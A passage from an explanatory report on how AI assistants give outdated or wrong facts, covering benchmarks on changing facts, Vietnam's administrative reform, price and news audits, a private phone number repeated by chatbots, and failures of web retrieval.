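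### Choosing the right answer but writing the old one

The format of a question also affects whether a model gives the newer value. *When Facts Change* (Nakshatri, Roy and colleagues, 2025) introduces evolveQA, a test built from dated announcements about Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services and World Health Organization reports on disease outbreaks. The test matches the correct answers to each model's cutoff, so a model could in principle have learned every current value from its training text.

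The 12 models answered 12–51% of the questions correctly when they wrote their own answers, and 53–76% when they chose from a list. Between 23% and 54% of the written answers were outdated. When a model wrote an outdated answer, it chose the current one from the list in 32–45% of cases, depending on the source of the questions. Some of those choices must have been correct by chance, so the models had learned the current answer in a smaller share of cases.

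Changing facts were harder than static facts from the same sources. For example, GPT-5-mini correctly answered 30% of the written questions about changing facts on Amazon's services and 55% of those about static facts. The score on static facts was also low, and many of those facts are rare, so change accounts for only part of the difficulty.

Telling the models the current date generally didn't help on evolveQA. This doesn't contradict the results of Hossain and colleagues, who studied only cases in which a dated question was already known to work. Specifying which product and property the question was about helped more, raising accuracy by up to 11 percentage points.

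### Vietnam's new map

The leading models of late 2026 have the same problem with a reform in Vietnam. On 1 July 2025, the country reduced its 63 provinces to 34, abolished all 696 districts, and replaced 10,035 wards, its smallest administrative units, with 3,321 larger ones. In *ViAdminShift*, Phan and Nguyen (2026) asked 67 models which province various old wards belong to. They counted a model as knowing about the reform if it named the right new province for at least half of the affected wards when the question mentioned the reform.

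Twenty models passed, but only one of them was among the 26 that the researchers ran on their own machines. The other local models, with up to 35 billion parameters, almost never gave the new province, however the question was worded. Their training text may have ended too early or included too little about the reform for them to learn it.

Of the 20 models that knew about the reform, 14 gave only the new province in 11% or fewer of their answers to plain questions. Putting "as of" and a recent month in front of the question raised that share to 100% for six of the 20, but only to 45% for one DeepSeek model and 20% for Claude Haiku 5.5. Some of the newest models did better even without the date. Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 gave only the new province about half the time. Claude Fable 5.1 usually named the old province and then added that it had changed, which at least alerts the user.

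A question that names an abolished district can be read as asking about the old map, so the old answer isn't always a mistake. To check this, Phan and Nguyen asked some of the models about wards by their new names, without mentioning a district. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 then gave the new province first in 85–93% of answers, so their earlier answers probably followed the wording of the question. The DeepSeek model still gave the old province for 82% of the ward names that had also existed before the reform.

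The position of the date also mattered. Some chatbot providers put today's date in the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's question. With the date there and reasoning off, 10 of 12 models still gave only the old province in 68–100% of their answers. With the date in the question and reasoning on, 7 of 8 models never gave only the old province.

Adding a date to the prompt can also cause new errors. It lowered the accuracy of two Chinese models, Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3, by about 20 percentage points on unaffected wards, because they placed some of these wards in a neighbouring province. A prompt that pushes a model towards newer answers therefore needs testing on facts that haven't changed.

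### Five states of knowledge

A changed fact can lead to several kinds of wrong answer. Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, compared the answers of six chat models with complete histories of who led, coached, chaired or owned an organisation. They sorted the answers into five states, depending on whether the fact had changed since the model's cutoff and whom the model named. The examples come from a Llama 2 model with a cutoff of September 2022:

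| State | Changed since the cutoff? | Whom the model names | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable-correct | No | The right holder | Mark Carney as head of the Bank of England in 2014 |
| Anachronism | No | A holder from the wrong period | Toshiba, instead of Sharp, as owner of the computer maker Dynabook in 2020 |
| Obsolete-current | Yes | The holder at the cutoff | Tom Wolf, instead of Josh Shapiro, as governor of Pennsylvania in 2024 |
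| Stale recall | Yes | An even earlier holder | Thomas Tuchel, instead of Luis Enrique, as coach of Paris Saint-Germain in 2026 |
| Confabulation | Yes | Someone who never held the post | Slaven Bilić, instead of Nikica Jelavić, as coach of the football club NK Lokomotiva in 2026 |

The answer about Pennsylvania is wrong only because the office changed hands after the cutoff. The answer about Dynabook was already out of date at the cutoff, so the cutoff does not explain that error. The answer about Paris Saint-Germain has both problems, because Tuchel had already left the club by the cutoff and the coach has changed again since then.

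Models often give outdated answers confidently. Elbadry and colleagues measured entropy, which is low when a model puts most of its probability on one next token. It averaged 1.1 for stable-correct answers, 2.0 for outdated answers and 2.9 for invented ones. About 31% of the outdated answers were more confident than the typical correct answer, and a warning based on high entropy missed 55% of the outdated answers. Such a warning therefore catches invented names more often than the names of former office-holders.

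The researchers also trained a classifier on each model's internal activity to detect whether a fact had changed since the cutoff. It scored 0.83–0.95, while standard measures of uncertainty averaged 0.49–0.57 (0.5 is chance). A model has no information about events after its cutoff, so the classifier probably relies on indirect signs, such as how long the last known coach had already held the job. The classifier built by Hossain and colleagues had a different and perhaps harder task, because it had to detect whether a newer name lay hidden behind an older one.

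### When the older value is still the right answer

Always choosing the newest value would not solve the problem either. When a law changes, the old version usually still applies to events from when it was in force, so a question about goods imported in 2015 may need the 2015 customs duty. Sobhani, Sayeedi and colleagues (2026), in *Time Present and Time Past*, wrote 3,050 questions about 644 Bangladeshi customs documents issued between 1969 and 2025. They chose nine recent models whose cutoffs covered all the documents, so changes after the cutoff could not explain the errors.

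The best average accuracy was 68.5%. When a question gave its date only indirectly, for example as three years after another date, the best result was 59.7%. Models also tended to give an answer they remembered confidently, even when they had the correct legal text. To answer such questions, a model has to link each value to the period when it applied, not just learn that one value replaced another.

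### Can developers write new facts into the weights?

*Continued pretraining* takes a finished model and trains it further on recent text. It can supply values the model has never seen, but it can also overwrite older facts. Pęzik and colleagues say that major updates to existing models are rare partly because of this risk and partly because large models are difficult to retrain.

*Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) measured such forgetting on a small scale. A model was trained on one new fact, then on ten more in turn, and then tested on the first. The training either repeated one statement of a fact or used varied examples of it. Accuracy on the first fact was 8–9% when the ten later facts were taught by repetition, however the first had been taught, and roughly 46% when they were taught with varied examples. The way developers present new facts can therefore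 greatly affect how well a model retains older ones.

Even when the model could no longer answer any question about the first fact, it often still gave the original statement a higher probability than before training. The model had kept some trace of the fact but could not use it, much like the facts that larger models encode but fail to recall. The experiment covered only eleven facts at a time, while a real update would have to add many thousands. *EvoWiki* (2024) tested continued training and retrieval on changing facts from Wikipedia. Both had difficulties alone, and combining them worked better.

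*Knowledge editing* is more targeted, changing selected weights so that the model gives a new answer to a particular question, ideally without affecting anything else. But changing one fact usually makes others out of date. If an editor updates the model's answer about who a country's prime minister is, its answers about which party leads the government and who the prime minister's spouse is may need to change too. Phan and Nguyen note that some editing tests check whether the model also updates facts that follow from the new one, but that even tests based on real changes often insert each change separately. A real event can change thousands of related facts at once.

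The Vietnamese results show that a model can learn an update through ordinary training and still fail to apply it to related facts. When asked about the 29 provinces that had merged into a province with a different name, GPT-6 gave the right new province for all of them without any hint. When asked which province old wards in those 29 provinces now belong to, it gave only the new province at most 11% of the time, although the answer follows from the merger.

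The new ward names were harder still, because a model can't infer them from the merger of the provinces and must learn each one separately as a long-tail fact. Even when the question mentioned the reform, Claude Opus 5.5 named the right new ward in 65% of cases, Fable 5.1 in 46% and GPT-6 in 40%. Four other models gave the correct new province for 68–84% of the affected wards but the correct new ward for at most 4%.

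Interventions can also damage answers that were already right, so a correction needs to apply only to the facts that require it. When Hossain and colleagues shifted the models' internal activity towards newer answers, they corrected 32–54% of the conflicts in a separate test set, but also changed the preferred answer in 15–21% of cases without a conflict. Their method acts only while the model answers and does not change its weights, so these figures do not measure the side effects of knowledge editing.

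Even a perfect updating method would have to run very often for some facts. According to the decay formula, a developer who wants at least 95% of the values to be correct at all times must update the model every h × log₂(1/0.95) ≈ 0.074h months. That means an update about every three and a half months for the office-holders and every week for the shop prices.

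## How often do AI assistants get phone numbers, prices and current news wrong?

In a September 2026 study, about 15% of the checkable prices that AI assistants gave were wrong. In a 2025 audit by public broadcasters, 20% of the assistants' answers about the news had major accuracy problems. The error rate for phone numbers is harder to estimate. Several people have received calls meant for businesses because an assistant gave out their private number, but the reports don't show how often the same assistants gave correct numbers.

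The products in these cases can often search the web, so a wrong answer could arise by any of the four routes, from a fact the model never stored to a web page that is old or wrong.

### A private number for a pharmacy

*El extraño caso del hombre cuyo número de teléfono* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) reports that in August 2026 an angry woman messaged Fernando, a 39-year-old Spanish engineer, on WhatsApp to demand a refund for an order from an online pharmacy. When he explained that he was a private individual, she sent him a screenshot in which Google's Gemini Flash gave his number as the pharmacy's. The Spanish newspaper El País published the story on 20 November 2026, according to Radar Digital's *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number* (2026).

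At least eight strangers called or wrote to Fernando between August and October. One woman asked about a laser treatment for menopause symptoms. Others asked about a used mountain bike, an order of mangoes in Toledo, or where to get a car cleaned. When Fernando could trace where they had got his number, it was usually from Gemini Flash. In one case, ChatGPT had given it to a Russian man who wanted to contact a restaurant about work as a cook.

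The reports offer two explanations. Fernando has had the number since 2021 and suspects that it once belonged to a company. *ChatGPT y Gemini dan por error el móvil de un particular* (Elia, 2026) reports that Linda Petrini, an AI safety researcher, considers it plausible that the assistants found the number on pages that link it to businesses. The error would then be a stale answer if the number came from the model's weights, or a retrieval error if the assistant fetched an old page. José Hernández-Orallo, a professor at the Polytechnic University of Valencia, suggests instead that the models generated the number without drawing on any business record. In that case, the models had probably never stored the right numbers and produced a plausible one instead.

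The variety of businesses makes an outdated listing an unlikely explanation, because the number is unlikely to have once belonged to a pharmacy, a clinic, a bicycle shop and a restaurant. An ordinary Google search for the number also found nothing, and Google suggested that the model may have made it up.

But chance alone can't explain the repetition. Spanish phone numbers have nine digits, and even with the first digit fixed, the other eight allow 100 million combinations. Hernández-Orallo's explanation is that models don't produce digits evenly, so some combinations come up far more often than others. It is still unclear why models from two companies gave the same number. They may have learned it from the same web page, or similar training may have made them tend to generate similar numbers.

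### Why one wrong digit does so much harm

If a model recalled each digit of a nine-digit phone number correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others, it would get the full number right only 63% of the time (0.95⁹ ≈ 0.63). Most of the wrong numbers would have just one wrong digit, but they would still be useless to the caller, whereas "about 1900" is a useful answer for a founding year of 1902.

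A wrong phone number also looks exactly like a correct one. Ordinary phone numbers lack the check digits that let a computer detect a single mistyped digit in an international bank account number before any money moves. If half of all possible numbers in a country are in use, a random wrong number has an even chance of reaching somebody.

A user who gets a vague answer, such as advice to look on the pharmacy's website, loses a minute. A wrong number can also harm the person who receives the call, who never used the assistant and can't correct the error. The caller may lose privacy too, as did the woman who described her medical concerns to Fernando.

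### Earlier cases and planted numbers

Similar cases had come to light before. Monitor's *Klepetalniki razkrivajo zasebne telefonske številke*, a Slovenian version of an article by Eileen Guo of *MIT Technology Review*, describes a Reddit user who received calls for about a month from strangers looking for a lawyer, a designer or a locksmith. The user blamed Google's generative AI. Rueda (2026), in *Cuando la IA da tu número de teléfono a desconocidos*, quotes Petrini on cases in which Meta's WhatsApp assistant gave a private person's number instead of a company's. These accounts are too short to show whether the numbers were invented, out of date or taken from a web page that was wrong.

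Petrini also describes cases with a clearer cause, in which Google's AI summaries showed false customer service numbers that fraudsters had put on the web. Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026) reports that ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI search have directed people to fake call centres for airlines, travel platforms and banks. When an assistant copies such a number from a web page, the error comes through the fourth route, and anyone who calls the number reaches a fraudster. The model may have repeated the page perfectly, so better recall would not have prevented the error.

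None of these incidents gives an error rate. Eight contacts in three months could come from a few dozen requests for business numbers or from many thousands, and most people who dial a wrong number never explain where they got it. Gemini Flash may be prominent in Fernando's case because small, fast models store fewer rare facts, or because people used it more often than other models.

A widely quoted growth figure has the same weakness. apd.cat's *Requests to delete data leaked by AI assistants grow 400%* (2026) takes the number in its title from DeleteMe, a company that people pay to remove their personal data from the internet. A 400% rise could be from 10 requests to 50 or from 10,000 to 50,000. The figure measures growth in the number of people asking for help, which also depends on publicity.

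### Three tests of prices

Prices are easier to test because a researcher can often look up the current one. Three firms, each with a commercial interest in the subject, ran such tests in late 2026. Product.ai is a startup that checks product claims, BeSeenByAI sells services that help companies appear in AI answers, and AIBuilder Marketplace lists and reviews business software. AIBuilder Marketplace published its results in *8 of 17 AI answers quoted a price we could not find* (2026).

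| | Product.ai | BeSeenByAI | AIBuilder Marketplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistants | ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity, free and paid | ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity | ChatGPT |
| Web search | Unclear | On | Probably on |
| Questions | 220, each asked five times per service | The price of 136 brands whose websites showed none, and of 50 that did show one | The price of 20 business tools |
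| Standard of truth | The current listed price | Comparison between assistants, then a check by hand | The vendor's pricing page on the same morning |
| Main result | 85% of 913 checkable prices were correct | 78.5% of answers gave a price although the website showed none | 8 of 17 answers included an amount that was not on the page |

Product.ai's questions covered goods such as laptops, televisions, mattresses and sunscreen. The News International's *Can you trust AI chatbots with your holiday shopping?* (2026) reports a total of 8,794 responses. Only about a tenth of them supplied the 913 prices that could be checked, and roughly 137 of those prices were wrong. The researchers asked eight versions of the assistants each question five times, so many of these answers probably concern the same few products. The 15% error rate is therefore less certain than it would be if the 913 prices were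 for different products.

When a price was wrong, the median error was $300. Cawley (2026), in *Study*, quotes the researchers as finding "almost no middle ground between exactly right and badly wrong". An assistant could easily be off by $300 if it quoted the price of a larger television or a better-equipped laptop, or if it missed the end of a big sale. The published figures don't separate prices for the wrong product from outdated prices. Without knowing whether the assistants searched, we also can't tell whether an outdated price came from the weights or from a web page.

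The study also gives rates of "costly errors", which varied widely between services. The rate was 56% for the free version of Gemini and 54% for the paid one, while Claude's was 44% for the free version and 21% for the paid one. Paid ChatGPT had a rate of 17% and paid Perplexity 14%. The News International doesn't define a costly error, so these percentages may cover wrong specifications as well as prices and are not comparable with the 15%.

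### Disagreement is not an error rate

Product.ai's most quoted result is that 86% of its questions produced a repeatable factual conflict, meaning that answers to the same question contradicted each other on a checkable detail. This result does not support Cawley's headline that AI shopping assistants are wrong 86% of the time.

Eight versions of the assistants will often conflict even if each is usually right. Suppose each version repeatedly gets some detail wrong on 22% of the questions, and their errors are independent. At least one of the eight will then be wrong on 86% of the questions (1 − 0.78⁸ ≈ 0.86). Real errors overlap, so this doesn't estimate the true conflict rate, but it shows that conflicts can be much more common than any single version's errors. Conflicts occurred on 97% of questions that compared two products and 75% of simple factual questions, probably in part because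 a comparison contains more details that can clash.

Two different prices can also both be correct if they come from different sellers. Southern (2026), in *Google AI Mode Prices Differ From Product Carousel For Same Items*, reports that Google's AI Mode often lists a different seller than the ordinary search results do for the same product. An expired price is harder to notice when every assistant gives it, because their answers don't conflict.

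BeSeenByAI measured how much disagreement reflects real error. According to The News International's *Your AI shopping assistant may be quoting prices stores never posted* (2026), its researchers asked three assistants how much each brand costs. Different assistants gave different numbers for 39.2% of the sites where a comparison was possible. The researchers then checked all 38 conflicts by hand:

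| What the check found | Conflicts |
|---|---|
| Different plans or billing periods | 17 |
| A wrong price for the right company | 10 |
| A price for another business with the same name | 6 |
| Practically the same price | 4 |
| A mistake in the researchers' own data | 1 |

Only 16 of the 38 conflicts involved a clearly wrong answer, or about 16% of the roughly 97 sites that allowed a comparison. The check did not cover sites where the assistants agreed, so it would have missed any shared mistakes. The cases were also unusually difficult, because none of these websites showed a price. The assistants disagreed about one-sixth as often when the price was clearly visible.

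### Prices that the seller never showed

BeSeenByAI also found that assistants usually give a price even when a brand's website doesn't show one. They gave one in 78.5% of answers about such brands, compared with 96.7% of answers about brands whose pages showed a price.

In a separate audit of 1,101 pricing pages, BeSeenByAI found that 32.8% had no price an automated reader could see. About four in ten of these companies withheld the price on purpose, for example because it depended on the number of users. The rest left it out by accident. Some of their pages loaded the price with a script that a simple automated reader doesn't run, so a person would see the price but an assistant might not.

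About a third of the answers about these 136 brands did not cite the brand's own website, and review and comparison sites made up roughly a quarter of the outside citations. Prices in those answers are not necessarily false, because some of the sites may have had the right price. Others may have copied it years ago, in which case the error came by the fourth route.

The six prices for a different business with the same name fit that description less well, because the source page may have been accurate and current but about another company. For the ten wrong prices for the right company, BeSeenByAI's co-founder Ben Pines lists several possible sources, including outdated pages on the brand's own site, third-party sites, competitors and invention. The reported results don't break the errors down by source. The test was a single run, so it didn't measure how much the answers vary from day to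 day.

AIBuilder Marketplace's test on 1 December 2026 illustrates the limits of automated checks. A program compared every amount in each of 20 answers with the vendor's pricing page. Three answers had no usable page to compare, which left 17. In eight of these, every amount was on the page, including all eleven in an answer about the sales software Close. Another eight contained at least one amount that was not on the page, and the remaining answer matched only in another currency.

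AIBuilder Marketplace says a missing amount is not proof of an error, because the amount may come from a help page, another region, or the conversion of an annual price to a monthly one. For the web host Kinsta, nine of the ten amounts were on the page. For the marketing software HubSpot, twelve were missing, but two others matched in a different currency, which suggests the program may have captured a price list for another country. Eight in 17 is therefore the share of answers that need checking, and the share with a wrong price could be much lower.

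### Outdated news

The main evidence on news comes from *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, a 2025 audit by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. Journalists from 22 organisations in 18 countries judged more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity on accuracy, sourcing, context and whether they separated opinion from fact. The journalists also examined the sources cited, so many answers probably drew on web search, but the published summaries don't show which ones did.

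EBU (2025) reports that 45% of the answers had at least one significant issue. That figure includes missing or misleading attributions, which affected 31%, so it is not the share of false answers. Gemini's figure was 76%, largely because of poor sourcing. The 20% of answers with major accuracy issues is closer to an error rate, but it combines invented details and outdated information, without a separate figure for either.

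Deutsche Welle (DW), Germany's international broadcaster, took part in the audit and found factual problems in 29% of the answers it examined. Some of the answers in the audit were out of date. According to DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, assistants named Olaf Scholz as German chancellor a month after Friedrich Merz had taken office, and Jens Stoltenberg as head of NATO after Mark Rutte had replaced him. The News International's *AI assistants distort news in nearly half their responses, EBU–BBC study finds* reports that ChatGPT also named Pope Francis as the current pope after his death.

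These are well-known people, so rarity doesn't explain the errors. Merz took office in May 2025, and a model in use a month later would almost certainly have finished its main training before then. Without a search, it could only have answered "Scholz" or guessed. Rutte had led NATO since October 2024, about eight months before DW's test, so some models' training text may have included the change. Those models could still have favoured Stoltenberg, who appeared in ten years of earlier news. If the assistants searched, they may have found old articles, or found current ones and still answered from their training. The examples don't include enough detail to show which of these happened.

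The assistants improved during 2025. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, compares the audit with a BBC study from February of that year and reports that the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% to 37%. The 37% seems to cover only the BBC's part of the later audit, since the overall result was 45%. The comparison covers all kinds of issues, so it doesn't show whether outdated answers became rarer.

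The audit covers products from mid-2025, and their successors have newer knowledge. The EBU was still citing the audit's figures in July 2026. That month, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) reported that 10% of people in an international survey used chatbots for news.

More recent evidence comes from Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity that has begun testing assistants repeatedly. Its first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, is named for how answers can change within a day. Disrupts' *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds* describes a ten-week audit of five leading models that found persistent failures on civic facts that change over time. Repeated testing suits such facts because a single test may fall just before or just after an assistant picks up a change.

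## How much does looking facts up help, and when does it fail?

Looking a fact up can make up for a weak memory and for an old training cutoff. Yet assistants that can search the web still quote wrong prices and name former office-holders, because retrieval takes several steps and any of them can fail. To give the phone number of the village pharmacy, an assistant must:

1. decide that it needs to search
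2. write a query that finds the right page
3. judge whether the page is current and trustworthy
4. reconcile the page with other pages and with what the model remembers
5. give the right number in the answer.

If each step succeeded 95% of the time, independently of the others, only 77% of the answers would be right (0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77).

### What a correct page does for rare facts

Early experiments skipped most of these steps. In 2022, Kandpal and colleagues gave GPT-Neo models the 300 words of Wikipedia surrounding the answer to each question in Natural Questions. Accuracy rose sharply, most of all for rare facts. The models now did best on the questions with the fewest relevant training documents, where they had done worst without the text. People who could read the text also did best on these questions. With the right passage in the prompt, a model's accuracy depended little on how often it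 had seen the fact in training.

The researchers then replaced the perfect passage with the top three Wikipedia passages from an ordinary keyword search. The search used BM25, a standard method that ranks passages by the words they share with the question and gives unusual words more weight. With these passages, the models beat the closed-book models at every level of frequency, and their accuracy on rare facts was no longer especially low. But the search found the answer a little less often when the fact was rare, so some of the difficulty with rare facts shifted from the model to the search. The test conditions were also favourable, because Wikipedia contained the answer to every question.

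Search still helps small models. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a developer's report on a new model, found that a smaller model with search did substantially better on short factual questions than a larger one without it. Test designers now assume that models' memory is weak. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) devotes part of its search test to questions about rare entities because models often haven't stored enough about them.

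### Current models with and without search

Kale (2025), in *Look It Up*, tested four models with their built-in web search and updated the results in August 2026. The first set of questions covers 783 facts from before the models' cutoffs, each tied to a date, such as who ran a company in 2021. The second covers 288 facts that changed after the cutoffs, such as who runs the company now. The last column shows a simpler system that always searched Google and gave the model a summary of the top two results.

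| Model | Past facts, no search | Past facts, built-in search | Changed facts, built-in search | Changed facts, fixed Google search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 52% | 85% | 68% | 88% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41% | 75% | 61% | 85% |
| GPT-5 | 76% | 91% | 71% | 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73% | 87% | 66% | 88% |

GPT-5-mini with search beat the larger GPT-5 without search on past facts. Changed facts were harder, even though Kale chose well-documented ones. The scores may understate what the products can do, because Kale allowed at most two searches per question and required answers to match accepted wordings.

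An early test of changing facts was FreshQA, by Tu Vu and colleagues. It separates questions whose answers never change from those whose answers change slowly or quickly, and adds questions that rest on a false assumption. Its answer key needs regular updates. Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, took 49 questions from FreshQA and 95 harder ones from two other sets, one of them SealQA. All 13 of their models did better overall with search, but by very different amounts:

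| Model | FreshQA, no search | FreshQA, search | SealQA, no search | SealQA, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 69% | 86% | 30% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57% | 76% | 16% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% | 80% | 16% | 33% |
| Qwen3.8, 27 billion parameters | 45% | 71% | 3% | 25% |
| Gemma 4, 31 billion | 29% | 35% | 11% | 11% |

Each FreshQA question counts for two percentage points here, so small differences mean little. SealQA rewrote each question until leading models failed it, which makes its scores a poor guide to everyday questions. The contrast between Qwen and Gemma is more informative because it shows that a model has to use search well to benefit from it. The two models are similar in size, but searching raised Qwen's FreshQA score by 26 points and Gemma's by only six.

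Search helps very small models least with fast-changing facts, which are the ones that most require it. *Search From the Start* (2026) reports FreshQA results for a 1.4-billion-parameter model that learned to search during its main training. The model correctly answered 43% of the questions about unchanging facts, 22% of those about slowly changing facts and 9% of those about fast-changing ones. A standard model of the same size scored 18%, 6% and 5%. The four-point gain on fast-changing facts is within the margin of error.

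Results are much better for news that many outlets report. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested six chatbots on 150 new questions a day for two weeks. They answered 88% correctly on average, and the best reached about 95%. Gemini 3 Flash made an error about once every 22 questions, and GPT-5 about once every seven. In 2022, the best search-based systems scored roughly 60% on RealTimeQA, a similar test. Such news is recent but not rare, so a search usually finds many good pages, while the pharmacy's new phone number may be on only one.

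### Deciding to search

Searching can also make answers worse when the model already knows the answer and the page it finds is misleading. *When Not to Trust Language Models* therefore proposed *adaptive retrieval*, which searches only when the subject's Wikipedia page views fall below a threshold. The researchers set a separate threshold for each kind of question because popularity matters more for some kinds than for others.

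Searching only when a subject's page gets few views works for rare facts but not for frequently changing ones. The pope's page gets millions of views, so a system following this rule would answer from memory and keep naming Pope Francis after his death. To decide when to search, a system needs to estimate how likely the answer is to have changed, as well as how rare the fact is.

Today's assistants usually make this decision themselves. In Kale's set of changed facts, every question used the present tense, often with a cue such as "currently", but the prompt didn't tell the models to search. They searched for 88–94% of the questions and got the rest wrong. GPT-5 searched for 92% and got about 77% of those right, or 71% of all questions. Of the 29% it got wrong, 8 points came from not searching and 21 from wrong answers after a search.

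On questions about past facts, searching corrected far more answers than it made wrong. Claude Haiku 4.5 searched for 681 of the 783 questions. Without search, it had answered 438 of these incorrectly and 243 correctly. Searching corrected 295 of the wrong answers and introduced errors into 33 of the right ones. The matching counts for the two larger models are less reliable because they conflict with those models' overall accuracy. Search fees were about one cent per question, so cost is rarely a good reason to skip a search for a fact that may have changed.

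### Finding the right page

Two people sorted a sample of the failed searches by cause. For changed facts, 39–45% of the failures in three of the models came from a poor query, for example one that left out a name or a condition. Another 40–48% came from pages that were old, unreliable or incomplete. In only 11–16% had the model found the right information and failed to use it. (GPT-5's shares add up to more than 100%.)

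The fixed Google search supports the same conclusion. It raised GPT-5's score by about 20 points, and missed searches can account for at most 8 of them. The rest must come from differences in the queries, the search engine or the way the system summarised the results, but the experiment doesn't separate these effects.

When a first search failed, a second seldom led to the right answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 76% of the changed facts it searched for once, but on only 27% of those it searched for twice. Models search again mainly when the first results are poor, so this gap doesn't mean that the second search did harm.

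Rare subjects are also harder to look up when they share a name with something better known. Braslavski and colleagues found 3,293 shared names among the nearly 41,000 rivers with an English Wikipedia page, and more obscure rivers were more likely to have namesakes. For example, there are eight Colorado Rivers, and a person who asks for the length of "the Colorado River" and means the one in Argentina will probably get a page about the famous one in the United States. The answer can then be wrong even if the page is accurate and up to date. Braslavski and colleagues didn't test how often assistants make this mistake, but the mistake caused some of the wrong prices that BeSeenByAI found.

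Some facts are not on any reliable page. If a pharmacy's own website is down and three directories list its old number, a search returns three pages that agree on the wrong number. The directories may have copied it from one another, so their agreement is weak evidence. Neither a better query nor a larger model would help.

### Judging dates and sources

Search results often mix current pages with old ones, and with pages that answer a slightly different question. Hu and colleagues tested how much this matters by giving models fixed sets of documents. Each set contained the correct evidence, so the models didn't have to find anything. GPT-5.4-mini got steadily worse as the other documents became more misleading:

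| Documents given to GPT-5.4-mini | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Correct evidence only | 71% |
| Plus outdated pages | 65% |
| Plus outdated pages and pages on a slightly different question | 56% |
| Plus old claims with new dates and invented claims | 43% |
| The same, with the site names hidden | 34% |

Outdated pages alone caused few problems because the model could use the newest page. This fails when the newer page answers a different question. For example, one question asks who has won Album of the Year most often. According to a recent page, Taylor Swift has the most wins among artists, which is true, but the question isn't limited to artists.

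The models relied heavily on each document's date and site name. Swapping the dates between correct and outdated documents lowered accuracy by 7 points, and swapping the site names between correct and false ones lowered it by 24. A site's name is a sensible clue, but it protects users only if false pages have suspicious names. The false pages in the experiment had such names (one was totally-real-news.info), but a fraudster with a fake call centre can choose one that looks official. The test in the last row of the table, which hid the names, may therefore be closer to what happens with a well-made fraud.

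Adding a first pass that removed irrelevant or unreliable documents raised GPT-5.4-mini's score from 43% to 58% with site names visible, and from 34% to 43% without them. But the same method lowered the score of GLM-4.7-Flash, a smaller open model, from 35% to 20%.

Hu and colleagues also looked for the causes of failure in live searches by GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They had the model answer again from the correct documents alone, then with the other search results added. If it answered correctly from the correct documents alone but failed when the other results were added, they attributed the failure to those results. They found that the other results were the main cause of failure, whereas Kale found that most failures came from poor queries and sources.

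The two studies counted failures differently. Kale gave each failure one cause, while Hu and colleagues allowed several and tested for misleading pages even when the original search had missed the right one. Hu and colleagues also used harder questions and newer models. Finding the right page may well be the main obstacle for simple questions, and choosing between pages may become more important as searches improve.

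### When an old page overrides a correct memory

An outdated page can make a model abandon a correct answer. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 cases in which official guidance had reversed: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the policies of online platforms. One legal case is the Chevron doctrine, under which American courts deferred to federal agencies for four decades until the Supreme Court overruled it in 2024.

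The researchers first asked each question without any document and kept only those that the model answered correctly. They then repeated the question with one short statement of the old guidance, taken from a dated official source. An answer counted as "poisoned" if it was no longer correct. These are the shares of poisoned answers:

| Model | Medicine | Law | Software | Platform policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
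| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion parameters | 76% | 62% | 35% | 54% |
| Qwen 2.5, 72 billion | 85% | 61% | 25% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 66% | 20% | 29% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 91% | 35% | 17% | 41% |

Larger models were not consistently safer. But the prompt in this experiment labeled the old text the "most current" documentation and included an instruction to follow it over prior knowledge, so models that relied on the old text were following instructions.

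A neutral prompt, which introduced the text only as retrieved documentation from a given year, gives a fairer estimate. With that prompt, the old guidance overturned 30% of the small Llama model's medical answers and 37% of the small Qwen model's. Adding an instruction to follow the text raised these rates to 66% and 75%. Also calling the text "most current" made no detectable difference. Developers who tell a model to trust its documents over its memory therefore make old pages much more likely to mislead it.

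Knowing more didn't keep models from being misled by outdated documents either. GPT-5.5 answered at least 92% of the questions correctly without a document, but it changed 74 of its 83 correct medical answers when given one outdated document.

These rates don't measure how often old pages mislead real users. The model saw one document, whereas a web search usually returns several, and some of them may contain the new guidance. Models tended to follow whatever document they received. Current documents had just as strong an effect as outdated ones, correcting 97–100% of the medical answers that models had got wrong.

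Ahmed and colleagues also tested whether dates help. For 50 reversals, they showed a model the same old document twice, once with the question dated before the guidance changed and once with it dated after. With dates alone, the number of old answers differed between the two prompts by only six out of 50 for the largest Qwen model and seven for the largest Llama. Adding a sentence stating when the guidance stopped applying led Qwen to switch correctly in all 50 cases and Llama in 47. The smaller models improved much less.

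Large models can therefore use an expiry date if somebody supplies one. Old pages rarely contain one, because their authors didn't know when the guidance would change. The publisher would have to mark the page as outdated, or the search system would have to link it to its replacement.

A simpler remedy is to rank newer documents higher. In tests with sets of one current and two outdated documents, this lowered the share of poisoned answers by 5 to 10 percentage points when the dates were accurate. It did little when dates were missing, and wrong dates could push the outdated documents to the top.

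### Why similarity search cannot tell old from new

Many assistants also search a private store of documents or notes. The usual method turns each text into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and retrieves the texts whose embeddings are closest to the question's. A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction.

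Suppose a store contains "The session timeout is 1800 seconds" and, from a later date, "The session timeout is 3600 seconds". Both sentences are very similar to a question about the session timeout, and the similarity score doesn't show which one is newer.

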